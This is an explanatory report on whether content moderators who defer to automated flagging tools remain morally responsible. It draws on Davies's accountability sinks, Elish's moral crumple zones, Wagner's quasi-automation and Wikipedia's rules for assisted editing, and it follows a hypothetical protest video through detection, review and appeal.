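# Accountability sinks in content moderation: are reviewers who defer to automated tools still responsible?

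## What an accountability sink is, and how a moderation decision is made

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a set of rules and deciding whether to leave it up, take it down or show it to fewer people. A few volunteers can do this for a small forum by reading everything. But people post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, *How technology detects violations*, 2023), and Meta has more than 15,000 reviewers (Meta, *Detecting violations*). Software therefore does most of the first sorting, and people confirm or reject some of its results.

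In this report, a *reviewer* is anyone who confirms, rejects or revisits a moderation decision, whether for pay, as a volunteer or on appeal. An *automated tool* is software that detects, scores, ranks or recommends action on content, from programs that match files against a list to large language models. A *flag* is the mark a tool puts on a post to show that it may break a rule.

When a platform wrongly removes a post, everyone involved can shift responsibility elsewhere. The reviewer can point to the automated flag, and the engineers can point to the reviewer, who made the final decision. The managers can point to a written policy that both the reviewer and the engineers followed.

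### Davies and the bumped passenger

Dan Davies, an economist and former bank regulator, calls this kind of arrangement an accountability sink in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). It absorbs the consequences of a decision so that nobody able to change the decision has to answer for it. In a Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he described the result as a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner".

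Davies's everyday example, reprinted in the essay *Accountability sinks*, is an airline passenger. A gate attendant tells her that the airline has given her seat to somebody with more frequent-flyer points. She points out what she paid, but the attendant can't help. She asks to speak to somebody who can, and learns that company policy doesn't allow that either. Davies observes that the airline addresses her as a faceless company, but she can only respond as though it were another human being. If she is a decent person, she walks away angry without taking it out on the attendant.

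For this to work, the arrangement has to prevent anything the passenger says or suffers from changing how the airline runs. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, quotes this point along with what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By that law, nobody can fairly hold the attendant accountable for the lost seat. But an attendant who had a working button to give the seat back would be accountable for not pressing it. Moderators do have such a button, at least on the screen, and much of the argument over their responsibility is about whether it actually lets them change the decision.

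Davies also describes a grimmer case, from April 1999, when a KLM flight from Beijing landed at Schiphol airport, outside Amsterdam, with 440 ground squirrels that lacked import papers. Nobody could send them on or send them back, and airport staff, on an order from the Dutch agriculture ministry, put all of them through an industrial shredder. KLM later called the order unethical. Its managers said employees had acted "formally correctly" in obeying but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies comments that the only safeguard was a vague hope that staff would disobey an order if it looked grotesque enough, and that it is unrealistic to expect somebody who follows orders 99 times to act independently on the hundredth. A moderator who has agreed with a tool's flags all morning is in much the same position when the tool flags something wrongly.

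Davies told Salon that he spent about a year writing a book on how terrible accountability sinks were, then changed his mind. He did so because no industrial society can run on individuals personally deciding everything, and because written rules protect people from the whims of whoever is deciding. Judges follow rules for that reason. He wants to rebuild the feedback link. Nehrlich (2024), in *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies*, offers as a model Toyota's stop cord, which any worker who sees a fault can pull to halt the assembly line. The equivalent in moderation would be a successful appeal that changes the tool's settings as well as restoring the post, so that the same setting doesn't remove the user's next post.

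### A second meaning of the phrase

The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow has since given the phrase a nearly opposite meaning. In *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, a December 2025 lecture published on Pluralistic, he imagines a salesman urging a hospital to dismiss nine-tenths of its radiologists and have the rest oversee AI diagnoses at superhuman speed. Under the salesman's plan, if the AI misses a tumour, the fault lies with the radiologist who signed the diagnosis. Doctorow calls this an accountability sink, crediting Davies, and says that the radiologist's real job is "to take the blame for the AI's mistakes".

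Doctorow had already used the term this way in October 2024, in Pluralistic's *AI's "human in the loop" isn't*. A human in the loop is a person who checks an automated system's output and can overrule it. Doctorow calls that person both an accountability sink and a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The usage has lasted. *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a review of the book whose manuscript the lecture was based on, singles out his example of a junior associate whose main job is to absorb blame.

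In Davies's airport example there is no one to blame, while in Doctorow's hospital example the blame falls on the nearest employee, who is there to take it. In both, the people who designed the arrangement are not held accountable. A moderation decision can fit both descriptions, because the user whose post was removed gets an unsigned form message while the company puts the error on an individual moderator's record. This report uses "accountability sink" in Davies's sense, to mean the arrangement, and "moral crumple zone" to mean the person who takes the blame within it.

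### Causing, answering, blame and liability

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate causing an outcome, having a duty that comes with a role, being liable in law and being morally responsible. People who argue about moderators tend to conflate causing a decision, being answerable for it, being blameworthy for it and being legally liable for it.

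When a moderator confirms a wrong flag on a journalist's video, the removal has several causes. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The tool's score, the moderator's click and the choice, perhaps made months earlier, of the score at which posts go to a human all meet this test. If the tool removes posts automatically unless someone steps in, the failure to step in is also a cause. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for blame and (with some complications where one party pays for another's acts) for liability, but never as sufficient for either. Placing all the responsibility on the person causally closest to the harm, typically the human in the loop, can scapegoat that person.

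Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A moderator usually has such a forum in their supervisor, but the user whose post was removed generally has none. An accountability sink is a failure of this kind of answerability, and it can exist even where many people are to blame.

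Blame requires more than a causal link. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts require that the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what the action might lead to, and was free to act differently. A moderator's situation may fail any of these conditions. For example, a moderator who sees a clip for a few seconds and cannot read the caption may have no way of knowing that the removal is a mistake. Porter and colleagues, and most of the literature they review, hold that AI systems can cause harm but cannot bear duties, guilt or liability. On this view, "the algorithm did it" may be true as a statement about causes, but it cannot shift the blame to the algorithm.

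Legal liability is about whom the law punishes or makes pay, and it can fall a long way from the act. An Italian court once convicted three Google executives of a data-protection offence over a video of four students assaulting a disabled person. The students had filmed and uploaded it. (An appeal court later acquitted the executives.)

### One post, from detection to appeal

Suppose a woman in Casablanca posts a 20-second clip of police beating a protester, with a caption in Maghrebi Arabic condemning the beating. The platform allows such footage if it raises awareness but not if it glorifies violence.

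Software first checks whether the clip is already known by computing a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with the hashes of banned material. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), explain that cryptographic hashes are unsuitable for this because changing one pixel produces a completely different string. Perceptual hashes record features such as the corners in an image or the frequencies in a soundtrack, so a copy with a watermark or a new border can still match. This works well against copies. In the 24 hours after the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019, users tried to upload versions of the killer's video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, and the company's systems automatically blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts.

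The Casablanca clip is new, so it matches nothing and goes to a classifier, a model trained on human-labelled examples to predict a post's category. The classifier outputs a score, such as 0.83 for forbidden violence. The score's accuracy depends on the quality of the labels, which is poor here. The digital-rights group EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic, partly because companies had hired so few annotators who speak it. According to leaked Meta documents that EFF also cites, the company's terrorism detectors wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time.

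Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how a model scores a post and a separate enforcement system acts on the score by deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to human reviewers. For example, the system might delete posts that score 0.95 or above, send those from 0.60 up to 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. These numbers are invented, but any real cut-offs involve a value judgement. If the score is an accurate probability *p* that the post breaks the rule, deleting makes sense when *p* × (the harm of leaving a bad post up) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (the harm of removing a good one). A cut-off of 0.95 therefore treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a miss, while a cut-off of 0.90 treats it as 9 times as bad. Somebody at the company sets the cut-off once for every post, and if they lower it from 0.95 to 0.90, posts that score between those two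 numbers are deleted without a reviewer seeing them.

At 0.83 the clip joins the human queue. Software routes it to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). Meta ranks the queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule (Meta, 2024). A complaint from another user does not guarantee human review, because technology alone settles some reports and others get no review at all. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reproduced the message Meta showed in cases where there was no review, in which Meta cited a high volume of reports and wrote, "we weren't able to review your report this time".

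When the clip reaches the front of the queue, a moderator has seconds to decide whether it breaks a rule and, if it does, marks which one. Commercial moderators often review hundreds of items a day. Their decisions then become training data for Meta's models, so when a moderator simply goes along with a flag, the model is trained on its own prediction, recorded as a human label. Quality auditors re-check a sample of decisions, and the results count towards the moderator's accuracy score. These audits measure whether the moderator applied the policy as written, so a removal that faithfully follows a bad policy passes.

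If the clip comes down, the woman can appeal. EFF wants human moderators to decide every appeal promptly. Meta also has an Oversight Board above the ordinary appeals process, a quasi-judicial body that can suggest policy changes. In Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with evelyn douek*, host Justin Hendrix says that this resembles a constitutional system, and douek, a legal scholar, replies that the picture is inaccurate. One reason to agree with her, as the clip shows, is that by the time anyone appeals, a threshold and a ranking have already determined what happens to most posts, and neither has been reviewed.

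People are taking a smaller part in this sequence. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", one system at a time, as each new model consistently outperforms the existing process in testing. In early tests, the new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People at Meta still write the policies, train and monitor the models, and make the most complex decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Human work is therefore shifting from single posts to the settings, where, according to Davies's law, much of the accountability already lay.

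### What deferring means

A reviewer can *defer* at several points in that sequence, which means letting the tool's output determine the decision instead of their own judgement of the content. A reviewer who watches the clip, thinks about it and agrees with the flag is not deferring. Deferring isn't necessarily lazy, because a reviewer may watch the whole clip, have some doubt and still go with the tool because it is usually right. Approving the output without examining the case is *rubber-stamping*. Ben Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for essentially automated systems that include a person only to rubber-stamp the output. A decision against the tool is an *override*.

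How reviewers defer to a tool depends on what the tool does. Some tools choose which posts reviewers see. Reviewers defer to such a tool by treating its queue as the whole job and assuming that everything outside it is fine, which involves hardly any identifiable act. A reviewer cannot override the ranking of a post that never came up, so under Davies's law, whoever set the ranking is accountable for that post.

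Other tools recommend a verdict, for instance by showing "violent content, 0.83" beside the clip. The reviewer then has to act, and deferring means pressing "confirm" because of the label. Most people have this case in mind when they talk about a human in the loop, and it is the case where the reviewer most clearly has the option to override the tool.

A tool's decision can also take effect unless somebody stops it. A reviewer then defers by doing nothing, or by upholding the software's action on appeal. How much this matters depends on the consequence. Gorwa and colleagues distinguish hard consequences, such as blocking and removal, from soft ones, such as flagging and downranking. The same software can play more than one of these roles. It put the Casablanca clip in the queue and suggested a verdict on it. Had the score been 0.96, it would have deleted the clip, and no person would have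 been involved until the woman complained.

### Three kinds of reviewer and four views

Reviewers differ in how much they can change. Paid moderators often work for contractors. *Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, 2025) describes platforms that outsource much of the work to countries such as the Philippines and Kenya, while the algorithms and guidelines come largely from the Global North. These moderators can change individual outcomes but not the algorithms or guidelines. Volunteer editors have more influence. On Wikipedia, where bots have long fought vandalism alongside people, editors have no quotas and can argue publicly about whether a bot should run at all. People who handle appeals can reverse a decision, but they can also defer to it, as well as to an automated score.

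There are four main views of who is responsible when a reviewer follows the tool. On the first, the reviewer is still responsible, because keeping the power to decide while giving up the judgement the role requires is itself an act, called *abdication*. On the second, the organisation is responsible, since it sets the quotas and thresholds, and the reviewer takes the blame for it. On the third, following a good tool can be the responsible choice, at least when the tool is more reliable than the reviewer's own reading of the post. On the fourth, splitting the decision between people and tools leaves a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions for it.

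## The view that a reviewer who defers is still responsible

On this view, a moderator who confirms an automated flag has made the decision herself. A moderator who opens the Casablanca clip sees the label "violent content, 0.83" beside it. The label is only advice, because the clip comes down if she presses "confirm" and stays up if she presses "reject". Similarly, a judge who signs a ruling that a clerk drafted has made that ruling, whether or not she read all of it.

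The platform's cut-offs strengthen the case that a moderator who defers is still responsible. The clip reached a person because the platform had decided that a score of 0.83 was not enough to remove a post automatically. A moderator who confirms every flag without checking the post reverses that decision. This in effect lowers the cut-off for removal from 0.95 to the bottom of the review queue, 0.60, without anyone at the company approving the change. By the same arithmetic as before, a cut-off of 0.60 treats a wrongful removal as 1.5 times as bad as a miss, while the platform's cut-off of 0.95 treats it as 19 times as bad.

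### Control and knowledge

The conditions for blame mentioned earlier reduce to control and knowledge, which philosophers usually treat as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). In the entry's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems directly to blame only if he knows what the button does, that pressing it is wrong (or at least what makes it wrong) and that somebody may get hurt. Some philosophers add that he must believe he could have left the button alone. If he took the button for a light switch, he appears to have an excuse.

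A moderator who has time to watch the clip has plenty of control, but it is harder to show that she knows what she is doing. If she confirms the flag without watching, she doesn't know that the caption condemns the beating, so she doesn't know that she is removing a permitted post. She can truthfully say that she never saw the caption, just as John can truthfully say that he thought he was turning on a light.

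### Choosing not to look

The usual answer is called tracing. Most philosophers think that ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. John may have thrown away the instructions unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a step a "benighting act", which leaves a person unaware that what she does later is wrong. Blame for the later act then traces back to the earlier one. The moderator's benighting act was knowingly leaving the clip unplayed.

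Manuel Vargas objects that in many apparent cases of tracing, the person did not meet the knowledge condition. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, outlines two strategies for answering Vargas and concludes that tracing is much less problematic when we examine the knowledge condition more closely.

Responsibility depends largely on how specifically a person must have foreseen the outcome. Vargas and Michael Zimmerman require her to have foreseen the specific kind of event that happened, while John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only more general foresight. If the tool's scores are accurate, about 17 of every 100 posts scored 0.83 break no rule. A moderator who confirms 100 of them unread can therefore expect about 17 wrongful removals, though she can't tell which. That satisfies the general standard. Under the strict standard, she could still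 say that she never foresaw the removal of a protest video. But she decides not to look only a second or two before she clicks, so it is much harder for her to claim that the outcome was unforeseeable than for someone who made the mistake years earlier.

Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen raise a more radical objection. If blame for ignorance depends on a benighting act, and blame for that act also requires awareness, then an ignorant person is to blame only if her ignorance traces back to something she did while believing it was wrong, all things considered. A moderator who skips clips out of habit, and has never thought about whether she should, would be blameless.

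Most philosophers think this excuses far too many people. One reply is that knowledge can count even when a person isn't thinking about it. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food still seems at fault, and a moderator can know from her training that flags are sometimes wrong without thinking of it before each click. Otherwise, people could escape blame by not thinking about what they do. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person can be blameworthy if she admits that her act might well be wrong. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy objects that the tracing account Zimmerman and Rosen rely on uses too narrow an idea of control. On capacitarian views, responsibility depends on whether the person was able to become aware of the problem.

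William FitzPatrick's reply is the most useful for moderation. He holds that people are to blame for ignorance that comes from vices such as laziness or incuriosity if they could reasonably have been expected to do better, given their abilities and the opportunities their social setting offered. A moderator with two minutes per clip had the opportunity to do better, but it is much less clear whether one with ten seconds did.

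### Owing an explanation

Blame is only one thing people have in mind when they call somebody responsible. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes three. An act is attributable to a person if it reflects her character, so that others can call her careless or generous because of it. She is answerable for it if others can ask what reasons she took to justify it, and assess those reasons. She is accountable if others may sanction her, through anger, public shaming or something harsher, for flouting a basic demand of their relationship. (Bovens uses "accountability" more broadly, to include having to explain oneself.)

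A moderator can therefore owe an explanation without deserving blame. Suppose someone asks why she removed the clip, and she says she watched it twice but misread one word of the caption, which would have been praise in her own dialect. She was right to answer, and her answer may clear her of blame. "The tool gave it 0.83" is a poor answer, because the platform asked for her opinion specifically on posts with scores like that.

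In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker had described two cases involving a couple, George and Martha. In the first, George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, and she quietly stops hoping for anything better. In the second, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks the cases involve different kinds of responsibility, but Smith thinks they differ in how serious George's failure is. She adds a version of the first case in which Martha blurts out that she doesn't like carnations. George has done nothing new, so it would be odd if her outburst changed the kind of responsibility he bears.

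Smith's account fits rubber-stamping well. She holds people answerable for much of what they overlook, because what they notice generally reflects what they think matters. So others can ask a moderator why she didn't play a clip, even if she never consciously decided not to. For Smith, how others should respond is a separate question that depends on how serious the failure was, their relationship to the moderator, and perhaps their own moral standing. A manager who allows ten seconds per post has little standing to scold a moderator for not watching a 20-second clip, but the woman in Casablanca can still fairly ask why it was removed.

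### Wikipedia's rules for assisted editing

Wikipedia's volunteers have put much of this view into writing. *The use of software tools and autonomous bots against vandalism* (de Laat, 2015) reports estimates of around 9,000 malicious edits a day to the English-language Wikipedia. Volunteers patrol for these edits with tools such as Huggle and STiki, which score new edits and show the most suspicious ones first. A patroller using STiki can accept an edit, pass on it if unsure, or revert (undo) it. If the patroller labels the edit vandalism, STiki automatically posts a warning to its author. Another tool, Twinkle, adds a menu of buttons for correcting edits, and the rollback button undoes a run of edits by the same person all at once.

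Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in 2024, assisted editing tools "leave the actual decision up to the user". Editors must pay attention to their edits and must not sacrifice quality for speed or quantity. If high-speed edits contain errors "an attentive human would not make", it is irrelevant to a dispute whether they came from a bot, a person using a script, or a person using no software. The editor has to stop or risk a block. The Wikipedia page for AutoWikiBrowser, a tool that speeds up repetitive edits, carries a similar warning: "You take full responsibility for any action you perform".

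Wikipedia's page for RedWarn, another patrolling tool, adds a reason: "You have the chance to review every action you make." This is the control condition, so it gives no reason to hold a reviewer responsible if they had no such chance.

Wikipedia's community chose editors for rollback based on their judgement, which makes it harder for them to say later that they left the judging to the software. According to Wikipedia's rollback page, as it stood in 2022, applicants needed a record showing that they could distinguish well-meant but flawed edits from vandalism, and those with fewer than 200 edits to articles were unlikely to be approved. Administrators could sanction an editor who persistently failed to explain reverts, but should first give the editor a chance to explain.

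On Wikipedia, the person who runs a fully automatic bot is responsible for its edits and has to repair any damage. De Laat observes that philosophers disagree about whether the makers of algorithms and bots are accountable, but Wikipedia clearly holds that they are. The makers must test a bot at length and defend it to a committee, the Bot Approvals Group, before releasing it. The programmer remains responsible for the program even when a patroller is responsible for a revert.

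Wikipedians have since applied the same thinking to text from chatbots. In 2025, English Wikipedia's editors let administrators quickly delete certain AI-generated articles, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* gives the ground for deletion as "LLM-generated pages without human review". One sign is a leftover phrase such as "Here is your article about…", which indicates that the submitter didn't proofread the text, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. English Wikipedia now prohibits AI-generated articles altogether, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), so reading a chatbot's article before posting it is no longer enough.

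InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) describes a similar guideline that Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted in May 2026. Under it, the person who adds or edits the material has final responsibility. Editors may still use a language model to translate, but only if they know both languages and check the result carefully, so permission depends on their ability to catch the tool's mistakes.

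These rules make editors responsible but don't prove that they deserve to be. A company could show its moderators the same warning and create a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for an automated system they have little control over. The rules are more convincing on Wikipedia because volunteers decide whether to use Huggle, how long to spend on an edit and when to stop.

### De Laat's doubts about the tools

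Even volunteers without quotas can be drawn into working too fast. De Laat, who patrolled Wikipedia himself for his research, found that STiki's daily leader boards turned the work into something like a computer game, which he calls "shooting the vandals". Some patrollers handled hundreds of suspect edits a day. The share they reverted as vandalism ranged from 5 percent to 80 or 90 percent, although none of them could choose which edit came next. De Laat takes this as a reasonable sign that at least some were overusing the tool. This is suggestive, but it doesn't identify any wrong reverts. Some of the spread could come from when people worked, since vandalism is more common on weekdays and in the daytime.

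In his own worst moment, de Laat reverted an edit that looked to him like obvious vandalism, because an editor had deleted several paragraphs without leaving a comment. The editor protested that contributors had agreed on the deletion on the article's discussion page, which was true, and de Laat apologised and undid his revert. He hadn't overused the tools. He had looked at the edit and made a judgement that he thinks any other patroller would have made. He bore little blame, if any, but he still owed the editor an answer, and the mistake didn't last because the editor could reach him by name.

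De Laat also argues that patrollers would lose their tact and restraint through disuse if bots took over the work completely. Patrollers need these skills because some apparent vandals are clumsy newcomers who would stay if somebody treated them kindly. By his account, bots were already removing half of all vandalism and sending a third of newcomers their first message. Losing these skills makes tracing harder, because a patroller who has relied on the queue for five years may no longer be able to recognise a well-meant edit, and he probably could not have foreseen this in his first week.

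The bots are admittedly more accurate. According to de Laat, human patrollers wrongly classed about one in 400 legitimate edits as vandalism, while the leading bot, ClueBot NG, had cut its rate to at most one in 1,000. But Wikipedia lets bots revert only the edits most likely to be vandalism and leaves the doubtful ones to people.

De Laat's deepest objection is to secrecy. Most contributors never see the patrolling, and the neural networks behind some of the scores are opaque even to experts. He thinks this stifles the public discussion that a democratic institution needs. The opacity also affects how a patroller can explain a decision. If nobody can say why the tool scored an edit highly, the patroller has to read the edit and find the reasons there.

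### Four moderators and the same clip

Suppose four moderators each receive the Casablanca clip, and all four confirm the flag.

One reviewer watches a video, reads its caption and wrongly concludes that it praises the police. She made up her own mind, so she has neither deferred nor abdicated. She is answerable for a bad judgement, and how much she is to blame depends on how careless it was.

Another reviewer watches the clip and sees that the caption condemns the beating. She thinks the clip should stay up, but confirms the flag to avoid a disagreement on her record. She abdicates, because her role requires her to use her own judgement and she set it aside while keeping the power to decide. If she believed that giving in was wrong, she is to blame even by Rosen's standard. Her case would be different if she had deferred because of good evidence that the tool classifies such captions more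 accurately than she does. She would then have used her judgement to weigh that evidence, though whether that is enough depends on what her role demands.

A moderator who has plenty of time but confirms the flag without playing the clip also abdicates, and hers is the clearest case of rubber-stamping. Her ignorance doesn't excuse her, because it traces back to her choice not to play the clip. If the flag had been correct, the woman in Casablanca would have had no complaint, but the moderator would still have abdicated and done her job just as badly, because she had no idea whether the flag was correct.

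The last moderator also confirms the tool's decision without watching the clip, because her quota allows ten seconds per post and the clip runs for 20 seconds. She rubber-stamps the decision but doesn't abdicate, because the quota left her too little time to form a judgement that she could give up. This excuses her only for posts she couldn't assess in the time allowed. Ten seconds is enough to read a six-word comment, so she does abdicate whenever she confirms a decision on one without reading it.

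### When the quota leaves no choice

Critics of the view will say that the hurried moderator is a counterexample, because she could not have done otherwise. Neil Levy holds that people are blameworthy only if they believed they had alternatives and understood their significance. Carolina Sartorio argues instead that a person can be to blame even if she knows she has no alternative, as long as this belief doesn't interfere with her deliberation. Sartorio's exception would cover a moderator who never cared about the clips and would have skipped them at any speed, but not one who skips them because of the quota.

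The hurried moderator could reject the flag instead, but that would also be a guess. If the scores are accurate, confirming flags on posts scored 0.83 without looking will be correct 83 times in 100, and rejecting them will be correct 17 times. An auditor who checks her accuracy will therefore mark her much higher for confirming, even though an unwatched clip at 0.83 should stay up by the standard behind the platform's automatic cut-off.

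Defenders of the view reply that she can still report the problem, refuse to confirm what she hasn't seen, or escalate the clip to somebody with more time. That is true of some workplaces, but each option has a drawback. Escalating takes some of her ten seconds, if there is a button for it, and she may lose her job for refusing. De Laat cites reports that outsourced moderators are often poorly paid. It is a lot to ask a worker with no savings to give up her wages over a quota that her replacement will meet anyway.

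Reporting is the least demanding of these options, and there the reply has some force. If she can tell a supervisor, without risking her job, that nobody can watch a 20-second clip in ten seconds, she should, and it is fair to ask her why if she didn't. But this makes her answerable for keeping quiet about the quota, which is a much smaller matter than being answerable for every wrongful removal it produces. Her report wouldn't have saved the Casablanca clip either, but her managers would have learned from it that moderators were confirming flags on clips they hadn't watched. If they had then kept the quota, they could no longer have pleaded ignorance.

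## The view that the organisation is responsible and the reviewer takes its blame

Other people decided that the moderator would have ten seconds for a 20-second clip. They also chose the score at which the clip reached her, the order of her queue and the rules she applies. On this view, those people and the company they work for are responsible for the wrongful removal in Casablanca. If the company marks the error against the moderator, it is blaming her for its own decisions.

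### Elish and Air France Flight 447

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the human operator of an automated system as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the operator takes the blame when the system fails, and people go on believing that the technology works. This can happen whether or not anyone plans it.

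One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for France in 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without those readings, so control passed to the pilots, without the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled back on the stick, and the plane climbed and stalled. He needed to push the nose down, and he had plenty of height to do it.

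The design of the cockpit made this harder. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his stick, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The nose rose so steeply that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right move, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

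French investigators found several causes in combination, including feedback from the aircraft's systems, the pilots' training and their responses. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish argues that the system had prepared the pilots to fly badly. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly, and then had to take over in an emergency. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. This one hadn't malfunctioned in any way the rules recognised, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed.

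### From pilots to moderators

Elish doesn't discuss moderators, but her point about certification also applies to them. A quality audit checks the moderator's decision, and the tool's score is only advice. If the tool wrongly gives a clip 0.83 and the moderator confirms the flag, the audit records the moderator's mistake but has no place to record the tool's.

Recent papers use Elish's term for similar cases. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies it especially to required human checks that amount to rubber-stamping, as when an operator is blamed for approving a triage category she had no way to check. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot, and who is blamed when she misses a dangerous recommendation. The paper argues that putting a human in the loop shifts liability to users and contractors, and many moderators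 work for contractors.

Elish also describes a case that produced no crumple zone and that resembles moderation in some ways. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. When a technician typed a certain series of commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it hadn't, so the technician gave another. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the software, and people blamed the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones to form mainly right after highly publicised accidents.

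Most wrongful removals get no publicity. When one does, the angry user usually blames Facebook, because she doesn't know which moderator made the decision. Like the Therac-25 technician, a moderator gets no signal that the software has made a mistake, and nobody spends months investigating a single deleted post. If moderators are crumple zones, they take the blame mostly inside the company, in records the public never sees.

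### Wagner on Facebook's reviewers

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, describes Facebook's content review system as quasi-automation, with people there merely to rubber-stamp decisions. His other examples are self-driving cars and border searches. At some borders, software uses airline bookings and social media data to pick out likely criminals, and a police officer decides whom to search. In theory the officer can ignore a suggestion, but Wagner, who spoke to people familiar with the practice, thinks officers are highly unlikely to do so, partly because the police also use each search to test the software. Yet the officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, while no legal framework made the software's developers liable for its errors.

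Wagner's account of Facebook is now out of date, and much of it comes from reports several years older than the article. Workers in call centres judged each post in a few seconds. Some in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day for a few dollars an hour. An algorithm chose which posts they saw, based on the number and subject of complaints, how urgent Facebook considered them, whether the media were covering the case, and whether a privileged source such as a judge had complained. According to anecdotal reports, dozens of users had to complain before a person looked at a post, except in urgent cases such as self-harm. Another algorithm then checked the workers' decisions for consistency. Wagner compares the work to coding a large dataset, which he considers very different from deciding what Facebook should carry.

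Wagner accepts that Facebook employed these workers partly because software couldn't yet do some of the work. But he argues that Facebook also employed them to suggest that users and staff had agency in a system where they had very little.

Wagner infers this motive from the system's design and offers no statement from Facebook to support it. Later events fit the more ordinary explanation at least as well. Meta's 2026 plan to move work away from reviewers would be odd if the company mainly wanted them for show. The plan does keep people for the most complex decisions, but either explanation could account for that. The rest of Wagner's argument doesn't depend on the motive, because a system can be quasi-automated even if nobody intended to deceive anyone.

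Wagner objects to the legal assumption, which he calls binary liability, that either a human or a machine must be at fault. Special rules for automated decisions apply only if no person is involved, so a company can escape them by adding a person who has no time to decide. Wagner wants the rules to cover these quasi-automated systems too. He adds that rubber-stamping hides who is at fault and leaves the automated system unchanged, because nobody recognises that it made the decision. Davies would call this a broken feedback link.

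### The seven criteria

Wagner proposes seven criteria for identifying quasi-automation. The table applies them to the hurried moderator, here working for an outsourcing firm, and to a volunteer who patrols Wikipedia with STiki.

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | Outsourced moderator | Wikipedia editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Too little time for the task | Has ten seconds for a 20-second clip | Has no quota and can pass on any edit |
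| Qualification | Too little skill for the specific task | Knows the rules but perhaps not the dialect | Has no formal training but needs a good record to get rollback |
| Liability | Heavy legal liability for failure | Has almost none | Has full responsibility for her edits under community rules |
| Support | Little help with demanding or disturbing work | Gets some counselling | Gets no counselling but can stop whenever she likes |
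| Adaptation | The person has to fit the system | Follows the queue, its pace and its categories | Chooses her own tool, though STiki chooses the next edit |
| Information | Relevant facts are missing | Sees the clip, caption and score, but perhaps not the thread around them | Can read the article's history and discussion page |
| Agency | The person cannot change the decision, or rarely does | Can press "reject", at some risk to her accuracy score | Can keep or revert an edit and defend her choice publicly |

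The moderator and the editor differ most clearly in time, information and adaptation. The moderator can't watch the clip or change her quota or software. The editor can read the discussion page, though de Laat's mistaken revert shows that patrollers don't always do so. The two differ less in qualification, since a moderator who speaks the right dialect may be better qualified to judge a caption than the editor is to judge an article on chemistry.

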